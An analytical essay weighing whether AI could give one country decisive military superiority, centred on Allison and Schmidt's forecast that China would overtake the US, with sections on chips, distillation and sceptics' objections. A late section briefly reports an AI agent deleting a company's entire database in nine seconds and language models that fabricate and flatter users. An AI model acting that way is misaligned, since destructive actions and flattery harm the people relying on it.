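# Could AI Give One Country Decisive Military Superiority? The Debate over Graham Allison's "AI Supremacy" Thesis

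## What decisive military superiority means and how AI might produce it

Decisive military superiority is a lead large enough that one power can impose its will on a rival by force, or the threat of it, with losses it will accept. Since 2017 political leaders have claimed that artificial intelligence (AI), software for tasks that people once thought required human intelligence, will give great power to the country that masters it first. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). In 2019 US Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years" (*Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). In the White House's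 *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of President Trump's advisers wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits".

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, used the idea to warn about China. In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, Allison and Schmidt (2020) argued that China was on course to overtake the United States within a decade, and that the leader would be the first to learn which of today's weapons AI makes obsolete, perhaps including aircraft carriers.

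These people made different claims. "Broad benefits" is a modest phrase, since a country could gain them without being able to defeat anybody. According to a military passage of the Action Plan quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the United States must "aggressively adopt AI" to maintain its "global military preeminence", so the aim there is to keep a lead it already has. Readers saw a stronger claim in the plan. A reporter at Breaking Defense found in it a "winner-take-all competition between great powers", and the summary of *The Myth of the AI Race*, a critical essay in Foreign Affairs, refers to "overwhelming" advantages where the advisers wrote "broad" benefits. They had some reason to read it this way, because Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

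### Three claims under one name

The weakest version of the claim is that the side with better AI is more likely to win a single engagement, such as one between two aircraft, two tanks or two groups of drones. Armed forces use the term "overmatch" for an advantage so great that the opponent has to stop using a weapon or tactic, because continuing would lead to defeat or destruction. The US Army also defines it more simply as the ability of one side's weapon to beat the other side's protection at will and without luck, though an army could have this advantage and still lose the war.

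Winning a regional war takes more than winning individual engagements. A war over Taiwan, for example, would consist of thousands of engagements, and a force that won most of them could still run out of missiles. The outcome would also depend on replacing losses, keeping airfields working and keeping allies in the war.

The strongest version is the power to disarm or coerce a rival that has nuclear weapons. To disarm it, an attacker must destroy or block nearly all of its nuclear forces before the rival can use them. To coerce it, the attacker must make a threat that the rival believes and fears more than giving way, even though the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Because Russia, China and the United States all have nuclear arsenals, a country would need at least this power to become "ruler of the world". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" goes further,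 meaning a lead sufficient for complete world domination.

Whether victory in a regional war counts as decisive superiority depends on how the loser responds. The winner of a war over Taiwan would have imposed its will on that issue with bearable losses only if the loser accepted the result instead of resorting to nuclear weapons.

People often cite evidence that AI gives an edge in individual engagements to support the claim about nuclear powers. For example, when Esper was asked in his speech how AI would change war, he described a tank commander whose crew now calls out targets by eye and with sensors. With AI, he said, software would constantly scan the horizon, tell a civilian truck from an enemy vehicle within milliseconds, find the tank whose turret was pointing the wrong way and swing the gun towards it. A human would then decide whether to fire. If this worked, it would win tank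 duels, but that doesn't support the claim about nuclear powers.

Esper also cited two historical examples. One was the Gulf War of 1991, in which he served and US forces beat the Iraqi army in days. The other was a Russian strike on Ukrainian battalions in July 2014, in which drones flew overhead, a cyberattack hit communications, and a few minutes of artillery fire then killed dozens of soldiers and destroyed most of their armoured vehicles. The Gulf War supports a claim about regional wars, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Esper credited the victory to guided bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. The 2014 strike halted one offensive. AI plays no part in his account of either, and he did not explain how these examples support his claim of a lasting advantage over China and Russia, the rivals he named. They also weaken his claim that the advantage would last "many, many years",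 since he went on to say that America's adversaries had studied the Gulf War and by 2014 had surprised the world with their progress.

Putin made a similar jump on the day of his "ruler of the world" remark. According to Amwal Al Ghad's *Putin*, a news report of the talk, he forecast that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost to the enemy's would be beaten. That might hold for a country with no other way to defend itself. It is an odd thing for a Russian president to believe about Russia, which would still have its nuclear missiles. (He also called an AI monopoly "strongly undesirable" and offered to share Russian know-how, which people who quote him tend to leave out.)

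### What AI does for an armed force

AI is a broadly useful technology rather than a single weapon like a missile. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed war by becoming part of almost everything. He described three military uses for AI: interpreting information, directing machines, and command.

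Interpreting information mostly means analysing data from sensors. Drones, satellites and radars collect far more than people have time to look at. Most current AI learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the simplest case, engineers give a program many images that people have labelled "truck" or "tank", and the program adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the labels. It can then label new images, often with a confidence score. Project Maven, a US military programme, applies this to drone video, and as Horowitz noted, the underlying task is the same as tagging holiday photographs. Such programs have trouble with whatever their training examples leave out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives the example of software for detecting a nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train it on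 simulated attacks because nobody has a large collection of recorded real ones.

The use of AI to direct machines is usually called autonomy. An autonomous machine gets a goal and some limits, and its software works out the steps. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous, and neither is a tripwire mine, which reacts without choosing anything. AI can also direct a swarm, in which many drones coordinate with one another. Autonomy appeals to militaries because the machine needs no crew and may not need a radio link, which an enemy could jam. Forces without it are human-reliant, meaning that their weapons need people aboard, at the controls or making each decision. AI might make these forces obsolete if Allison and Schmidt are right.

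In command, AI can help the people who run a battle by combining reports from many units, forecasting what the enemy will do and suggesting which unit should strike which target. In a 2026 AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In his 2018 article, Horowitz allows that AI forecasts could either guide human commanders or trigger action by other software.

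Much military AI doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Esper talked about predicting when vehicles will break down and auditing the Pentagon. Hegseth's strategy includes general AI models for three million staff and a project to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". AI could also strengthen a military indirectly, through the economy. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz pointed out that a general-purpose technology makes a country richer, and that some of the money can go to its armed forces. He added that nobody yet knows whether the security benefits of AI rise in proportion to how advanced a country's AI is. A 20% lead on some measure of AI may therefore produce a military advantage much smaller or larger than 20%.

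### The decision loop

Most explanations of why AI might matter so much in battle rely on speed and on the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of combat devised by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. A fighter pilot observes the other aircraft. He orients himself by working out where the enemy is going and who has the better position. He decides on a turn or a shot, and he acts. By then the situation has changed, so he starts again.

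Suppose, for illustration, that pilot B needs two seconds to complete a loop and the software flying aircraft A needs half a second. By the time B acts on what he saw, A has acted four times and, at 250 metres per second, flown 500 metres. B keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists, while A can dodge B's fire and aim at where B is about to be. Soldiers call this getting inside an opponent's loop. Allison and Schmidt used the duel between two pilots to explain why armed forces will have to adopt AI, then drew on computer games to conclude that the country with the best AI will win.

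Military leaders apply the same idea to whole armies. In 2021 the US Army's chief of staff said that overmatch "will belong to the side that can make decisions faster", and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, has talked of operating at "machine speed". The loop does apply at this scale, but acting takes up a larger share of it. Acting may take a second in a dogfight, while in a campaign it includes sailing across an ocean and reloading ships. AI speeds up acting much less than it speeds up observing, orienting and deciding. If deciding takes a tenth of the cycle, even instant decisions shorten it by only a tenth. Esper's tank also leaves firing to a person, so one step in its loop still runs at human speed.

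The Department of War's strategy also uses "Speed wins" as a heading, but Hegseth meant the pace at which an organisation buys and learns. He wanted new commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and called "cycle time and adoption rates" the "decisive variables". An air force could be slow in this sense even if its software were the fastest in use, because it might have bought that software three years after its rival did.

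### Five conditions for the full claim

AI would let a country disarm or coerce a nuclear-armed rival only if five things were true of that country.

To gain decisive military superiority through AI, a country has to lead in AI overall and in the kinds of AI that are useful in war. Having the "largest AI ecosystem" described in the Action Plan may or may not amount to such a lead.

A country's armed forces have to adopt the technology by turning it into trained units, doctrine and supply. Horowitz's standard example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 and at first saw it as a way to carry spotter planes for its battleships, while the Japanese and American navies made it a mobile airfield and changed naval war. US officials worry about adoption more than their talk of dominance might suggest. The White House plan identifies slow adoption as the bottleneck for AI, particularly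 in large, established organisations. Esper told his audience that the Pentagon's buying system was slow and its culture averse to risk. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's strategy as the Pentagon's third for accelerating AI in four years. It is also hard to know which country is ahead. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the United States has no standing way to compare itself with its competitors in emerging technologies.

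The systems have to work in combat, against an enemy who is trying to jam and deceive them. Armed forces can misjudge how well the systems will do this. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it.

A military advantage from AI is decisive only if the rival cannot copy or counter it in time. Horowitz's 2018 article uses the machine gun as a warning. The gun helped attackers while only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it stays close to commercial AI, and slowly if the important parts come from defence laboratories. How long a lead must last depends on how the leading country plans to use it, since six months could be ample for a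 three-week war but useless for a decade of pressure.

Last, the rival must be unable to retaliate with more damage than the leading country would accept. The main obstacle is the second strike, nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack, such as missile submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land.

A claim about single engagements requires only the condition about combat and enough adoption to field the technology. A claim about a regional war requires the first four conditions and at least some restraint from the loser. The claim about a nuclear-armed rival requires all five, so its probability is found by multiplying theirs together. The table gives each condition a 0.7 chance of holding if the ones above it hold.

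| Condition | Chance, given those above it | Chance that all so far hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead in AI | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Adoption by the armed forces | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Performance in combat | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| No timely copy or countermeasure | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| No unacceptable retaliation | 0.7 | 0.17 |

The 0.7s are invented to show the structure, and the 0.17 is not a forecast. But with real estimates too, someone can think each condition is more likely than not and should still bet against all five holding. The result also depends heavily on the inputs. If each condition has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.59. If the first four are at 0.7 and retaliation is at 0.1, it is about 0.02, and further evidence about fighter pilots or drones could do little to make the claim likely.

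Multiplying probabilities in this way can also make the estimate too low. Almost any claim looks unlikely when someone splits it into enough steps, especially if they forget that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. A country that already leads in AI, has rebuilt its forces around it and has won battles with it may be very hard to catch, so 0.7 could be too low for the fourth condition. The product also applies to only one named country, and the chance that some country achieves decisive superiority is higher.

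### Three positions

One of three recurring answers to the claim is that AI will be decisive, meaning that some country will meet all the conditions, or enough of them to beat its main rival in the war that matters. Esper, Putin, Allison and Schmidt all spoke this way.

A second group holds that AI matters a great deal in war but spreads until the main powers are level again. They can accept that one country might lead in AI, adopt it throughout its military and find that it performs well, but they expect rivals to erase the advantage by copying the technology and developing countermeasures. *The Myth of the AI Race* belongs to this group, and its subtitle states that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. Paul Scharre (2026) similarly wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision-guided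 weapons. Scharre still thinks that a military which adapts badly could fall behind, so on this view a country has to work to maintain parity.

The remaining answer is that military AI is overhyped and will disappoint during adoption or in combat, before copying or retaliation becomes relevant. Herbert Lin (2026) comes close to this position in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, which traces the US military's optimism about such technologies to psychology, culture and competition for budgets.

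## Allison and Schmidt's case that China will overtake the United States

Among people who expect AI to be decisive, Allison and Schmidt made the most detailed case that China would be the country to gain from it. Allison (2019) set out the argument in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay for the magazine The National Interest. He wrote that he had spent a year on the subject with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", whom he did not name. In August 2020 Harvard's Belfer Center published a version with nearly the same opening and with Schmidt as co-author. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), which Schmidt reviewed in draft, widened the comparison to six technologies, including chips and biotechnology, and updated many of the AI figures. The three publications mostly restate one argument rather than provide separate evidence. For example,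 the 2021 report credits Schmidt with the judgement that China is a "full-spectrum peer competitor", a phrase from Allison's own 2019 essay.

In October 2026 Allison moderated a Harvard forum on the AI race with Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had helped run the national commission on AI that Schmidt chaired. Both guests put the United States ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The article includes no comment from Allison on whether he still expects China to overtake the United States.

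### The indicators

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which many Chinese had thought too hard for any machine. Allison and Schmidt began their case with this shock, which they called China's "Sputnik moment". President Xi Jinping then set targets for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. To show how far China had come, Allison and Schmidt compared it with the United States under six headings.

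| Heading | Allison and Schmidt, 2020 | Allison and colleagues, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product markets | WeChat Pay has 900 million users in China, Apple Pay 22 million in the US; iFlytek's speech software has 700 million users, Siri 375 million | Apple Pay up to 44 million; the other figures unchanged |
| Financial markets | 9 of the 20 most valuable internet companies are Chinese; the top ten AI start-ups split five and five | 7 of the 20 are Chinese; the start-ups split seven to three in favour of the US |
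| Papers and patents | China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents in 2018; it should lead in the top 1% of most-cited papers by 2025 | China passed the US in total AI citations in 2020; same forecast for 2025 |
| Competitions | Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest; 84 gold medals to 52 in the school informatics olympiad | 88 gold medals to 55 |
| Talent | China has 185,000 computer science graduates a year, the US 65,000 | China should have twice as many new science and engineering PhDs by 2025 |
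| National environment | Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumber the unwilling five to one; Americans split evenly | The US has "essentially conceded" face recognition over privacy, as in 2020 |

(The survey behind the figures on data sharing asked people whether they would share data in exchange for benefits or rewards. Allison and Schmidt presented it as a finding about applications that improve public health and safety.)

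Some of these figures have little to do with AI. Hundreds of millions of people pay with WeChat because it is convenient, which does not show how well Chinese software can perform military tasks such as finding a submarine. Allison and Schmidt saw data as the link, because every payment leaves a record that lenders can use to train software that judges borrowers. Two of the financial indicators also moved against their argument within about a year, as the table shows, though the 2021 report still concluded that China was laying the groundwork for a "generational advantage".

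The talent figures have a similar problem. Allison and Schmidt wrote that four in five Chinese students who go abroad now return home, whereas three decades earlier only one in twenty did. But among the people who matter most here, Chinese students who take an AI doctorate in the United States, more than 90% stay for at least five years, according to a footnote by Allison and colleagues.

Allison and Schmidt argued that the outcome depended on whether AI progress in the 2020s came mostly from implementation or from breakthroughs. Implementation, meaning the application of known methods to more and more tasks, would favor China, because it had the data, the engineers and a government determined to promote AI. The United States would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs such as deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, because its companies employed half of the world's best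 AI researchers and could recruit from every country. Their forecast that China would overtake the United States only makes sense if they thought implementation was the more likely source of progress.

### The dispute over data

Allison and Schmidt's argument depended heavily on China's advantage in data. They called China the "Saudi Arabia" of what they considered the century's most valuable commodity, because it had both the records and a large, cheap workforce to correct and label them. They quoted a venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese face-recognition firms had a million times as many images as American ones.

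Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and his co-authors thought that people had greatly exaggerated China's advantage in data. According to a short CSET summary, Matheny's objection is that data is not "a general-purpose resource". A barrel of oil can fuel a tractor or a tank, but software trained on shopping records learns about shoppers. A navy that wants software to recognise submarines by their sound needs recordings of submarines, which 1.4 billion people with smartphones do not produce.

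The best reply to Matheny accepts his premise that data is useful mainly for the task it came from. If so, a country that collects far more of one kind of data gets a lead in that task, and its rival can't make up the difference with other kinds. Face recognition is the obvious example, because privacy concerns keep the United States from competing. I think this reply works, but it supports a much smaller advantage than the phrase "Saudi Arabia of data" implies, and one more useful to a police force than to a navy. The 2021 report repeats the Saudi Arabia comparison even though it lists Matheny among its key sources.

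### From games to war

The military part of the Belfer Center essay takes up three paragraphs. One covers Esper's prediction and the duel between two pilots, which led Allison and Schmidt to conclude that sending a human pilot against an AI would become irresponsible. In another, they ask whether drone swarms will make aircraft carriers obsolete at a thousandth of the cost, and whether AI that combines data from many sources will find stealth aircraft such as the F-35. They don't answer either question, so citing the essay as a prediction that drones will beat carriers misreads it. They do assert that the leading country will find out first, and that "the company, country or team with the best AI will win".

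Their evidence for the second assertion is two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo and AlphaStar. AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. StarCraft is closer to war than Go is, because each player sees only part of the map. Allison and Schmidt wrote that the programs had defeated "all competitors". AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8% of active human players in 2019, a remarkable result, but some people could still beat it.

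The bigger problem is that AlphaStar's record comes from games against people. It supports the claim that software can beat humans at such games, but a war between two AI "peers" would pit good software against slightly better software, and the record is no evidence about that kind of contest.

Allison and Schmidt's other example, American football, shows why better software might not help much. The offence chooses to run or pass, and the defence tries to guess which. Suppose the defence stops the play whenever it guesses right and fails otherwise. If the offence has habits, the defence can use software to learn them and guess right more than half the time. But if the offence chooses each play by tossing a coin, the defence will be right half the time however good its software is, and the offence needs no software to do this. Skill matters more in real football and war than in this example,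 and people are bad at behaving randomly, so better prediction would still be useful, though it wouldn't guarantee a win.

AlphaStar also learned under conditions that no armed force has. Both players in StarCraft start with equal forces under fixed rules, and the program receives the result of every game. Each version of AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of up to 200 years. An army can practise in simulations, but its software will then learn any mistakes in the simulation, and the enemy may use a weapon that the programmers left out. Allison and Schmidt limited their claim to "structured" contests. Their critics mostly dispute how much of war is structured in that sense.

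### The submarines of 1914

Allison and Schmidt argued that the country leading in a technology is the first to learn what it can do. They relied on one example, from a morning in September 1914, when a single German submarine, U-9, sank three British armoured cruisers and killed nearly 1,500 men. In their account, Germany knew what submarines could do because it led in developing them, while British admirals found out too late, after spending their money on a battle fleet that had become "largely obsolete".

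Britain, however, was ahead of Germany in submarines. The Royal Navy got its first submarine in 1901, five years before the German navy, and had the larger submarine force when war broke out. Admiral John Fisher, who gave Britain its modern battleships, had predicted a decade earlier that submarines would transform naval war. The attack therefore surprised the country with more submarines and more experience of them, which is close to the opposite of the lesson Allison and Schmidt drew. The cruisers were also old and were steaming slowly without destroyers to protect them, and two of them stopped to help the first one hit.

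The battle fleet then did most of what Britain had built it to do. From Scapa Flow in Orkney, it confined the German surface fleet largely to the North Sea and protected the blockade that cut Germany off from overseas trade. The German fleet came out to fight at Jutland in 1916 but failed to break the blockade. German submarines sank no British dreadnoughts, the modern type of battleship, during the war.

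Submarines came much closer to winning against merchant ships. In April 1917 Britain, its allies and neutral countries lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The Admiralty had resisted using convoys, but it then began sending merchant ships in groups escorted by warships, and losses among ships in convoy fell to about one in a hundred. Fear of submarines and mines also made British admirals much more cautious about where they took the battle fleet. Battleships did become obsolete in the 1940s, but more because of aircraft than submarines.

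This history partly supports Allison and Schmidt, since a cheap new weapon restricted an expensive old one and nearly starved a great power. But Britain found a countermeasure within three years, and Germany, which had relied on the new weapon, lost the war. The precedent of 1914 suggests that analysts should ask what escorts and tactics carriers will need, as well as whether drones can sink them.

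### The forecasts in late 2026

Allison and Schmidt gave dates, so their forecast is easier to check than most in this debate. In August 2020 they expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years and China then to "catch up and pass us quickly". By December 2026 China was still a few months behind.

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Because the best Chinese models in these comparisons are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, this also roughly compares the two countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By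 December 3 it was 93 days behind, because this method adds a day to the lag every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led in open-weight models by about three months.

Other general measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. Mozilla's figures also contain the best evidence that Allison and Schmidt's prediction may still come true, but later than they expected. The length of task doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch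 up in a little under a year, though trends like these often change.

The gap is wider in hacking, which is closer to military use. In a July test by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was found to be six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This gap may also be closing. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for two recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

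At Allison's forum, Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months, while Bajraktari called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The benchmark figures all exclude unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The forecast about papers matters less than it seemed to in 2020, whichever country now leads in the most-cited 1%. Leading AI companies publish little about how they build their best models, so a country can lead in citations even if its models are worse. Allison and Schmidt also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips through the 2020s, and so far it has.

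Allison and Schmidt have a fair defence of their main forecast. Their essay warned that China would overtake the United States in *applying* AI, which a benchmark of the best models does not measure. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. Bajraktari described a Chinese "playbook" of acquiring a technology, building it at home, scaling it up and selling it cheaply abroad, as with solar panels and drones. The decade that Allison and Schmidt had in mind also has more than three years left.

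### Chips and distillation

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which developers run on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and since 2022 the United States has banned the export of the most advanced ones to China. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or train for less time, and can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

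Sullivan, who was at the White House when the controls began, attributed most of the American lead to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to closer to 40%. Remote access means renting time on chips in another country, which the export ban did not cover. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this route with a new rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and requires additional licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries.

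Distillation has helped China stay close despite export controls. A developer sends a strong model, the "teacher", hundreds of thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones, without needing to see the teacher's parameters. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites Stanford researchers who did this in 2023 for $600, working with a Meta model that had cost $82,000 to train. He considers distillation a major reason the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, and he thinks it makes export controls insufficient.

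Chris McGuire, an analyst who discussed Kimi K3 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, draws nearly the opposite policy conclusion. He argues that distillation replaces only part of training and that a developer still needs chips for the rest and for running the finished model. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took illicitly from American laboratories. McGuire adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model could pick up the name from the many Claude answers on the web. He estimates that China is six to eight months behind the United States and thinks it is becoming more reliant on American technology.

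Elbaum and McGuire could both be right about the past few years. Distillation could have narrowed the gap while the American advantage in chips kept it from closing. But a company can distill a model only after the model's owner has made it available, so distillation is more useful for following the American companies than for overtaking them. To overtake them, a Chinese company would need advances of its own and the computing power to exploit them.

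This is awkward for Allison and Schmidt, who wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power". They could say, and may well be right, that their forecast assumed the trajectory of 2020 and that the export controls changed it. But the controls could have changed it only if computing power mattered a great deal, so Allison and Schmidt would have to give up one of their reasons for the forecast. By 2021 Allison and colleagues had moved some way towards accepting the importance of computing power, since they listed hardware as well as algorithms among the breakthroughs that would favour the United States.

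The size of the gap also limits what either country could gain in the way Allison and Schmidt described. If the leader learns first which weapons AI has made obsolete, a country six months ahead might learn this six months before its rival. An aircraft carrier takes years to build, and a navy would need years to replace its carriers with something else, so the rival would lose little by learning second. A six-month lead could matter far more with a hacking tool, which an armed force can use as soon as it works.

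## Why sceptics doubt that AI will be decisive

Sceptics doubt that AI will be decisive in war for two different reasons. Some think AI cannot do the work war requires, because there is too little reliable data, the enemy lies, and nobody can state the goals precisely. Others think AI will work well enough but that a lead in it won't decide much, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology and rivals may copy it in the meantime. Better models would answer the first objection, but they wouldn't persuade someone who expects a rival to match them a few months later.

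### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay split every decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and match these to the four steps of the OODA loop. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. They define judgment as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, and they argue that this makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

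Better software can make the identification of targets more accurate, but somebody still has to weigh the harm of hitting the wrong target against the value of hitting the right one. Suppose that software reports a 90% chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 10% chance that it is a bus. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting a bus. Firing makes sense if 0.9V is greater than 0.1C or, more generally, if the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is greater than C/(V + C). A commander who thinks that hitting a bus is five times as bad as destroying a launcher is good has a threshold of 83%, so he fires. If peace talks open tomorrow and he now thinks it is twenty times as bad, his threshold rises to 95% and he holds fire.

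Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear goals | Machines can do it alone, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

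They expect AI to do best in military office work, because operations usually involve poor data and difficult judgment, which AI handles worst. Lindsay added in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI's success in business may be a poor guide to how it will perform in war, because companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and courts to enforce the rules, while war is uncertain, rare and anarchic. Brenner accepted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but argued that the data needed to foresee a surprise attack is often unavailable and that an enemy may use AI to fake some of it.

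The enemy can also react. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary can invent tactics that are not in any training data, corrupt the data itself, or put forces where an attack on them would cause outrage. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive, nearly the opposite of what Allison and Schmidt expected.

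The argument about judgment is stronger for some kinds of war than for others. Soldiers occupying a city face the problem of the bus at every checkpoint, and the right answer changes with local politics. A navy hunting submarines in the open ocean seldom faces it. Its commander can decide in advance how much a hit is worth and how harmful a mistake would be, and Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can then apply that one human judgment to many cases. Judgment is therefore less of an obstacle to AI in a naval war between great powers than in a counterinsurgency, but a lack of data is a greater obstacle, because no two great powers have fought a major naval war since 1945.

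### What the AI of 2026 has changed

Some of this argument is now out of date. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that nearly every impressive achievement of AI was a triumph of prediction, and they treated that as a limit. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of a text, yet the models have learned to plan and to write software, including for tasks that nobody had prepared labelled examples of. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The US military used language models in the 2026 war with Iran to prioritise targets and plan strikes. People still worked alongside the models, as the table would suggest, but the models were doing work that had previously needed trained staff officers.

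It also looks less certain that judgment will remain a human task. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" to mean choosing aims and handling situations that planners did not foresee. A model given enough examples of officers' decisions could predict what a commander would want in an unforeseen situation, so part of judgment would become prediction. People would still choose the aims, but that would do little to protect an adversary, because a government that had decided to sink a fleet could leave the rest to machines if they were good enough.

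AI models have improved, but in war they would still have to work against an enemy. Paul Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that language models still make things up and tell users what they want to hear. He describes an AI agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds in April 2026. An opponent in war would constantly try to cause such failures, which nobody was doing in this case.

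An opponent would also cut communications. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI works only with a network connection, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI for places with poor or no communications, but it was still at an early stage. Engineers can fit smaller models inside a drone or a vehicle, so losing communications would limit how capable AI at the front is without ruling it out.

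The AI of 2026 is thus not limited to narrow tasks with plenty of data, but it may still break down against a clever enemy. The war with Iran is weak evidence on that point because Iran was far less powerful than the United States.

### Slow adoption

An analyst at CSET assessed military AI using an older concept, the "revolution in military affairs", which means a new way of fighting, often driven by technology, that makes the previous way obsolete. American planners adapted the concept from Soviet theorists of the 1980s, who feared that Western sensors and precision weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in numbers. The analyst argues that a revolution combines new technology, military systems that use it, new methods of operating and new organisations. German armoured warfare had all four, including new methods such as fast attacks led by tanks, and new organisations such as separate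 units for tanks and infantry.

The analyst found fast but uneven progress in AI technology, mostly immature military systems, and almost no change in operations or organisation, and concluded that AI was unlikely to transform war in the near term. The assessment covers programmes from the early 2020s, and its description of the technology is now out of date, though its description of the organisations may still be accurate. Scharre reports that more than a million of the three million people at the Defense Department with access to AI models have used them, but an army can give all its staff chatbots without changing how it fights.

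Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, expects this kind of change to take decades. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Manufacturers had industrial dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on factory productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout, which they could not do while a single engine drove everything through shafts and belts. Navies were also slow. In 1914, some forty years after the dynamo, only about half of the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns electrically from one central position. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the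 2050s. They add that such delays may be getting shorter.

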